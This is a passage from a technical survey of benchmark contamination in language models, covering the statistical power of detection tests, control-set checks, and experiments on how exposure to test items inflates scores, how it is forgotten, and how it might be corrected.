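| 0.10 | 0.53 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 71% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 35% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 18% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

"None" means that the test would lack 80% power even if the model had trained on every item. This is common. Many of the scores for pretraining data had AUCs of about 0.52 (an e of about 0.07), and at that level detecting even full exposure would take about 1,200 items. Halving the smallest fraction the test can detect takes four times as many items.

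These figures assume that the tester knows the clean average exactly. In practice, the tester estimates it from a control set of n items, and has to replace m in the formula with

1 / (1/m + 1/n)

With 198 benchmark questions and 198 control questions, the effective sample size is 99, and the smallest detectable fraction for e = 0.5 rises from 35% to 50%. With only 250 control questions, that fraction cannot fall below 31%, however large the benchmark is.

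A better score can raise e, but Shihab and colleagues prove that no score computed from the model's outputs can raise it above ρ, their measure of how much those outputs differ between exposed and clean items. If α × ρ × √m is close to zero, no test of the outputs can do much better than flagging benchmarks at random. The limit doesn't apply to a signature that clean models practically never produce, such as a long canary string, because a single occurrence is enough to flag the benchmark.

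The mixture model also assumes that training on some items doesn't affect scores on the others. That was not true for MuSR, where training on half of the benchmark raised scores on the other half just as much.

### How well the formula worked

Shihab and colleagues measured e on one part of their data and used it to predict the power of tests on another part. Across six combinations of model and text source, the predictions explained between 83% and 98% of the variation in power. However, the exposed and clean texts came from different sources, and a classifier could tell them apart without using the model, so the result supports the mathematics but is not evidence that the tests detected exposure.

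They then made fairer comparisons by splitting a single source at random and continuing to train small models on one half. Of 12 combinations of model and source, nine passed the check that the two halves were alike. The formula's sample sizes were too small in all nine, giving between 1% and 74% power instead of the intended 80%. In the eight cases where the researchers could estimate how many items the test needed, the formula's sample size was typically about 59% of that number.

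The measured values of e carried over reasonably well from one part of the data to another, at least in an earlier round of these experiments, so they were probably not the main cause of the shortfall. The heavy exposure in these experiments made e larger than 1.6, so the formula gave sample sizes of only 14 to 72 items. The bell-curve approximation is poor with so few items, which may explain the shortfall, though the researchers did not isolate the cause. The formula may be more accurate for the weaker signals in a typical audit, which require more items. If it fell short by the same proportion there, the 22% for 500 items would become about 29%.

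A better method is to simulate the test. The tester draws many artificial audits from calibration items, runs the real test on each, and increases the number of items until the power is high enough. The resulting sample sizes gave between 78.5% and 92% power in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the simulated power never reached 80%, so the method gave no sample size. The formula gave a sample size of 22 items for that case, which achieved only 1% power.

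Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower bound on α that holds with 95% confidence whatever the distribution of the scores. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 averages 0.5 on clean items and 0.7 on exposed ones, and the tester has 512 benchmark items and 250 known examples of each kind. The bound would typically be only 9% if the model had trained on the entire benchmark, and zero if it had trained on 20% of it. In every experiment the bound was zero, which is always correct but gives no information about α. Showing that α is above zero when it is actually 10% or 20% would take about 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group.

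### Checking the comparison first

None of these calculations can correct for a bad control set, so Shihab and colleagues require four checks before anyone interprets a result. The most important is to train a classifier only on the text of the items, not the model's outputs. If it can distinguish the control items from the benchmark items, the contamination test may be detecting that difference rather than memorization. In their stricter version, the 95% interval for the classifier's AUC must not extend above 0.55. The six comparisons between different text sources failed, with AUCs of about 0.95. A check like this might also have caught the false positives on MMLU and DROP.

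Another check is whether clean items have similar scores in clean and contaminated models. If they don't, training has affected more than the exposed items. The scores for each kind of item should also stay the same as the exposed fraction changes. The tester has to count near-duplicates, rewordings and repeated answers from one source as a single item.

*Excess Separability* sets the same requirement for the text. It names two approximate substitutes for use when nobody divided the items at random before training: a commissioned matching set, such as GSM1k for GSM8K, and the held-out part of a training dataset.

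A comparison can pass the text check and still be inexact. In an experiment on models' internal activations, *Excess Separability* used a baseline to correct for differences in the text, and one result had a p-value of 0.0075. The p-value rose to 0.0745 when the calculation included uncertainty in the baseline.

### Reporting a null result

Suppose a benchmark's makers write 800 questions, publish 400 chosen at random and keep the rest private. A year later, an auditor tests a new model that provides token probabilities. A classifier given only the text of the questions separates the published set from the private one with an AUC of 0.51 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.55), which is close to chance, so comparing the model's results on the two sets is acceptable.

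The auditor doesn't know e, because nobody outside the company can say which questions this model has seen. Based on experiments with open models, the auditor plans for e = 0.5 and also considers 0.25. With 400 questions in each set, the formula uses 200 in place of m, so the smallest detectable fraction is 35% for e = 0.5 and 70% for e = 0.25.

The published questions are slightly more predictable than the private ones, by 0.04 standard deviations, with a standard error of √(2/400), or 0.07, and a one-sided p-value of about 0.29. Reporting "no contamination detected" would be true but misleading, because the test could have missed substantial contamination. The upper 95% limit on the difference is 0.04 + 1.645 × 0.07, or about 0.16. Since the expected difference is the exposed fraction α times e, the result rules out exposed fractions above about 31% if e is 0.5, and above about 63% if e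 is 0.25. If e is below 0.16, the result can't rule out any exposed fraction, even 100%.

A proper report would give these limits along with the p-value and the text check. It would also explain that the test looked for the original wording, so the limits don't apply to translations or to a model that trained only on the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends a similar record of what kind of contamination the auditor looked for, what access they assumed, how they calibrated the test and analysed false positives, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the training cutoff.

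### Combining several tests

An auditor who is unsure about one test can run another, but the second result is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose a benchmark has a 20% chance of being contaminated, and each of two tests has 40% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A positive result is eight times as likely if the benchmark is contaminated as if it is clean. One positive result raises the probability of contamination from 20% to 67%, and a second positive result from an independent test raises it to 94%. If the second test always makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 67%.

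Perplexity, zlib scores and Min-K% Prob all use the same token probabilities, and testers often use the same control set for all three. If the control questions are inherently harder to predict than the benchmark questions, all three will suggest contamination, so their agreement adds little evidence. The order test would be a better second test because it needs no control set. It assumes instead that the order of the benchmark file is arbitrary.

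The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 is stronger for this reason, although it all comes from completion tests. Wu and colleagues compared MATH-500 with newer problems, and their result could be misleading if MATH-500 questions were easier to guess. Anand compared Qwen with other models on the same questions, which should then have been easier for the other models to guess too. That comparison could be misleading if Qwen were better at completing maths problems in general, but when given 60% of the text of the newest problems, Qwen completed none of them exactly.

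Two tests can disagree without either being wrong. A model that trained on shuffled questions could pass the order test and still reproduce some of them. Even tests with similar aims can catch different items. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that three methods with the same false-positive rate identified largely different training images when applied to image classifiers. Three runs of one method with different random seeds also identified largely different images.

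The auditor should decide in advance how to combine the results. With three independent tests like those above, the options are:

| Rule for flagging a benchmark | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Any test is positive | 14.3% | 78.4% |
| At least two are positive | 0.7% | 35.2% |
| All three are positive | 0.01% | 6.4% |

If the tests share their errors completely, all three rules give 5% false positives and 40% power, the same as a single test.

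Auditing many models or benchmarks creates a similar problem. With 20 independent tests and no contamination, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value will be below 0.05. Dekoninck and colleagues allowed for this when they checked their reference models by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the n p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/n, and flags the first k. If the lowest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02 and the rest are above 0.05, the limits for the first three are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so only the first two are flagged. On average, no more than about 5% of the flags should be false. The procedure can't correct for a biased control set, which can lower every p-value that depends on it.

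## How much exposure raises a score

Inflation is a causal quantity, because it depends on how the same model would have scored without the exposure. Even a complete list of the benchmark items a model trained on isn't enough to measure it, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway and might have seen others early in training and forgotten them. In the earlier example of a model that trained on 20 of 100 items, an auditor who sees its 18 correct answers can't tell which 12 it would have given anyway.

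*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked item as wrong without changing the total number of items. In the example, the score would fall from 66% to 48%, although the model would have scored 60% without exposure. The Anti-Hack score is a useful lower limit on the clean score if the list of leaked items is complete and training on them didn't help with the others. It is too low as an estimate of the clean score, especially for strong models, which would have solved most of the leaked items without exposure.

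### Comparing flagged and unflagged items

Developers who can search their training data often compare a model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the items that the search did not flag. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call the difference the estimated performance gain. If the search flags a fraction p of the items,

estimated gain = p × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on unflagged items)

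They used this gain to judge the search rules, reasoning that a good rule should flag items that models answer better. They tried four rules on 13 benchmarks with four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models. The best rule scored each item by its longest match with the training data, and with it they found a significant gain on 10 of the benchmarks. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA.

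Overlap did not always come with a gain. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, the rules flagged up to about half of the items, but the overlap had no measurable effect on scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also estimates virtually no gain on Natural Questions, despite flagging 52% of its items. Larger Llama 1 models gained more from overlap than smaller ones on GSM8K but less on TriviaQA, perhaps because they already did well on TriviaQA and had less room to improve.

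The comparison is misleading when flagged items are easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, and exposure has no effect on it:

| Items | Easy | Hard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flagged | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 80 unflagged | 32 | 48 | 60% |

The estimated gain is 0.2 × 20, or 4 points, but the actual inflation is zero. This could easily happen, because easy questions tend to be short and formulaic, and more likely to appear elsewhere online. The estimate can also be too low. Singh and colleagues list estimates from earlier model reports, and some for GPT-3 are as low as −9.8 points. Exposure is unlikely to have hurt the model that much. The flagged items were probably harder, or there were too few unflagged items for a reliable comparison.

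Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a search through enough rules could favour one that simply flags easy items. For each model and benchmark, they also chose the threshold that made the gain most significant, which tends to inflate the reported gains. They may still be right that developers have underestimated contamination, since the rules in earlier reports missed many matches.

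One remedy is to compare items of equal difficulty. *Excess Separability* recommends estimating each item's difficulty from the share of reference models that answer it correctly, using models that are older than the benchmark or have verified clean training data. The tester then resamples the two groups to have the same mix of difficulties. In the example above, this would remove the whole difference. However, models that predate a recent benchmark may fail nearly every item in it, in which case their results can't be used to distinguish easy items from hard ones.

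### LeakScale

An experiment can avoid the problem by comparing each item with itself. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, did this in September with programming tasks that no amount of skill could solve. (This is Divyansh Singh. Aaditya Singh led the study of search rules.)

In one kind of task, a Python function keeps only the records whose value is at least some threshold. The model has to choose the threshold from 3, 5, 7 and 9, and nothing in the task indicates which is right. Each task has an arbitrary label, called its key, and a private list matches each key to the correct option. A program inserts the model's choice into finished code, and the mark depends on how that code behaves on hidden test data. Singh kept a task only if exactly one option passed on all the test data and each of the others failed on at least a quarter of it.

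There were 2,048 task families, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. Each family consisted of the original task, a paraphrase, and a version with a changed structure, in which the data fields or database tables had new names. Singh divided the families in each language into two balanced halves and trained two adapters for each model, one on the answers to each half. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. Every family therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not, and both had received the same amount and kind of training. The effect of exposure is

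effect = average over families of (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the other adapter)

Singh collected 16 answers from each adapter to each version of each task. These are the effects in percentage points:

| Model and language | Original task | Paraphrase | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
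| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Accuracy without exposure was always close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. All twelve 95% intervals for the gains exclude zero. Each family serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gains. This is strong evidence that exposure caused them.

The sizes of the gains are much harder to apply elsewhere. Each adapter trained on each of its answers 64 times during fine-tuning, 32 times in each of two formats. Accidental contamination during pretraining would usually be far lighter. The models also could not have worked out the answers through skill, so they had no correct answers without exposure. A capable model taking an ordinary benchmark would already get many questions right, and exposure to those answers would not raise its score.

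Singh probably also made the gains smaller by applying the adapters at a scale between 0.28 and 0.44, where 0 switches an adapter off and 1 is normally full strength. At full strength, the models might have recalled many more answers. The scale differed among the four rows of the table, and one row also used a higher sampling temperature. The table therefore can't establish that Gemma is more susceptible than Mistral on SQL, although Singh treats such differences as real. Each adapter also had only one training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

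### Inflation that survives rewording

In LeakScale, exposure added an average of 6.3 points on the original tasks, 6.3 on the paraphrases and 4.1 on the tasks with changed structure. A perturbation test comparing the originals with the paraphrases would have measured about zero inflation. Comparing the originals with the restructured tasks would have detected 2.3 of the 6.3 points on average, and none in two of the four rows.

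This is partly because all three versions keep the same key and correct answer. But ordinary paraphrases also keep the answer, so a small drop after rewording is weak evidence that a score is accurate.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares an ordinary leaderboard with one that uses paraphrased questions to control for contamination. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed well-supported signs that contamination had affected one model differently from the others. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises all the scores by similar amounts. That may be true, but the comparison has the same problem. If contaminated models keep their advantage on paraphrases, the two leaderboards would agree even if some models had gained much more than others.

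### Writing out a memorized solution

Many benchmarks now require a model to write a full solution, which is harder to do from memory than choosing a multiple-choice answer. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how contamination affects such benchmarks using MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set.

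Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, which is about 2% of the largest model's training data, and reached the maximum at the highest numbers of copies.

The models' loss on the solutions responded much sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

loss = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is the amount of computation used in training and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean training data, they estimated E at 3.59. Nearly all the contaminated models had a lower loss than that, including most of those trained on a single copy. The paper describes one copy as worth more than an infinite amount of computation, although this relies on extrapolating a curve from five very small models. The contrast between loss and score is more useful here. A test based on token probabilities could correctly detect a single copy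 that had added almost nothing to the score.

The models had memorized little beyond the text of the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the largest model solved at most 0.04% of them at any dose. This is the opposite of the LeakScale result, probably because a LeakScale model had to remember only one value, while these models had to start and then continue a long memorized passage. These models were also too small to solve the problems without a memorized solution.

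Length matters because a model that is reciting has to get nearly every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will finish a 50-token solution 61% of the time and a 500-token solution only 0.7% of the time. In practice, a model usually becomes more confident as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t roughly follows

loss(t) = E + A × t^(−α)

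with new values of E and A. If E is clearly above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is greater than 1, the errors die out fast enough for the chance to level off, and the model can recite solutions of any length. Only heavy contamination had this effect.

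Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, also affected scores. Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40, to the level of an uncontaminated model. The paper therefore calls high temperature a "truth serum". However, a model that can solve the problems may also make more mistakes at a high temperature, so a tester would need to know how much an uncontaminated model's score drops.

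The same number of copies reduced loss more in larger models. Further training on fresh text diluted the effect. When the researchers trained models for up to 16 times as long, loss on MATH fell in the lightly contaminated models but rose in the heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems also lowered loss in models that had seen fewer than about 10 copies and raised it in models that had seen more. The researchers suspect that the heavily contaminated models were losing memorized solutions faster than they were learning mathematics. If so, a benchmark score may fall after fine-tuning because the model has forgotten test solutions rather than because it has become worse at the task.

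### Forgetting during long training runs

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the effect of exposure on multiple-choice questions. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining data at random positions, held back 10,000 others, and removed near-duplicates so that training on one question would not help with another. These are the percentages of correct answers for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computation:

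| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 96 |
| 350 million | 45 | 56 | 70 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 95 |

Four copies raised scores by 6 to 16 points, a much stronger effect than in the MATH experiment. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly takes only a small shift in probability towards the right option, whereas writing out a solution requires the model to stay correct over many tokens.

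Many recent models train on far more than the standard 20 tokens per parameter, and the gain shrinks as the training data grows. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies gave an advantage of 18 points at twice the standard amount of data and no measurable advantage at 15 times. To test whether the model was forgetting, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies during one early stretch and then continued training on other text. After another five times the standard amount of data, the model had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so forgetting seems to require new text.

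The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B. Adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through pretraining raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting result in a separate training run, but suggests that some apparent effects came from differences between the groups of questions, so small gaps need careful interpretation even in a controlled experiment.

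Forgetting is partly a result of weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. After T steps, the share of an earlier update that remains in the weights is roughly

(1 − learning rate × weight decay)^T

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of a gradient update remains in the weights after 100,000 more steps. From similar calculations, Bordt and colleagues infer that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. In their experiments, a small model forgot faster than the formula predicts, but they didn't test forgetting in any model larger than OLMo-7B.

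None of this protects much against contamination late in training. The paraphrased GPQA questions entered Soofi S during annealing, when little pretraining was left to dilute them and the learning rate was falling, which slows the decay of their effect.

Forgetting may also be reversible. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit, 2026) found that inflation fell close to zero after 25 billion more tokens of pretraining but returned after post-training on clean data. A model that scores the same as a clean one after pretraining may therefore still gain from its exposure after post-training. Fine-tuning raised scores only on the contaminated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also raised them on related benchmarks that the model had not seen, so some of the leaked material apparently helped with other problems too. These results seem to conflict with the finding that fine-tuning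 made heavily contaminated models worse at MATH, but those models were very small, had seen the copies throughout pretraining, and were judged by their loss on the solutions.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that score inflation in reasoning models came mainly from fine-tuning on benchmark items. A short period of reinforcement learning on benchmark questions gave about the same scores as reinforcement learning on clean ones. However, it made earlier contamination harder to detect, even though scores could remain inflated.

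### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If contamination were the main reason that benchmark scores rise, benchmarks with private test data should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such a difference in a study of 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

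saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that keeping test data private doesn't prevent saturation.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could hardly have detected a difference. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, a random draw of four from the 60 would give the same result about 6% of the time. Finding no difference is therefore not good evidence that privacy doesn't help.

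Saturation is also different from inflation. The top models can have similar scores because they have all learned to do the task, and a contaminated benchmark can remain unsaturated if contamination raised some models' scores much more than others'. The index treats a benchmark of n items as if it had √n, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. On a test with 10,000 items, top scores of 90% and 88% would count as high saturation, even though a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

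Private data isn't always unseen, as the leak of Cursor's codebase showed. Private benchmarks also saturated in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, which is at most weak evidence that contamination isn't the only reason scores converge. The study doesn't show how much of any model's score comes from exposure, and the researchers say their analysis doesn't identify what causes saturation.

### Why no single correction factor works

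It would be convenient if exposure added a fixed number of points per exposed item, because an auditor could then estimate the exposed fraction and subtract. The experiments give very different numbers:

| Experiment | Exposure | Accuracy without exposure | Gain on exposed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, models of 7 and 31 billion parameters | 64 examples per answer in fine-tuning | 25% (guessing) | 3 to 11 points |
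| Schaeffer and colleagues, up to 344 million parameters | 1 to 10 copies in pretraining | Near zero | Very small |
| The same models | About 1,000 copies or more | Near zero | Very large |
| Bordt and colleagues, up to 1.6 billion parameters | 4 to 144 copies in pretraining | 42% to 52% | 6 to 54 points |
| The same study, OLMo-7B | 4 copies partway through pretraining | Not at chance | 17 points, later about 2 |

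Suppose an auditor knows that a model trained on a fifth of a benchmark. The score inflation would be 0.6 points with the smallest gain that Singh measured, about 11 points with the largest gain that Bordt and colleagues measured, and zero if the model had forgotten the items.

The number of copies explains only part of this range. Inflation also depends on how much training followed the exposure, the size of the model, and whether the test is multiple choice or requires a full solution. It depends most on how many items the model could already solve, so a correction factor measured on weak models would be too large for strong ones.

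A developer could instead measure the factor for its own model. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes inserting some test items into the training data at known rates. The developer then uses these items to learn to predict which correct answers come from memory, and corrects the score on the rest of the benchmark accordingly.

The paper tests this in a simulation with models from *Hubble* (2025), a project that trained pairs of models on the same data, one with inserted test items and one without. The researchers used about 4,000 inserted items for calibration. From the remaining items they drew test sets of 500, 30% of them contaminated, and compared the corrected scores with those of the model trained without the inserted items. Which correction worked best depended on how accurately the developer could predict memorization and correctness.

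The planted items would have to resemble the accidental contamination in wording, number of copies and timing, or the correction would be wrong for the reasons above. Only the developer can plant them, and only before training, so the method can't be used for leaks discovered afterwards, such as the one in Grok 4.5.
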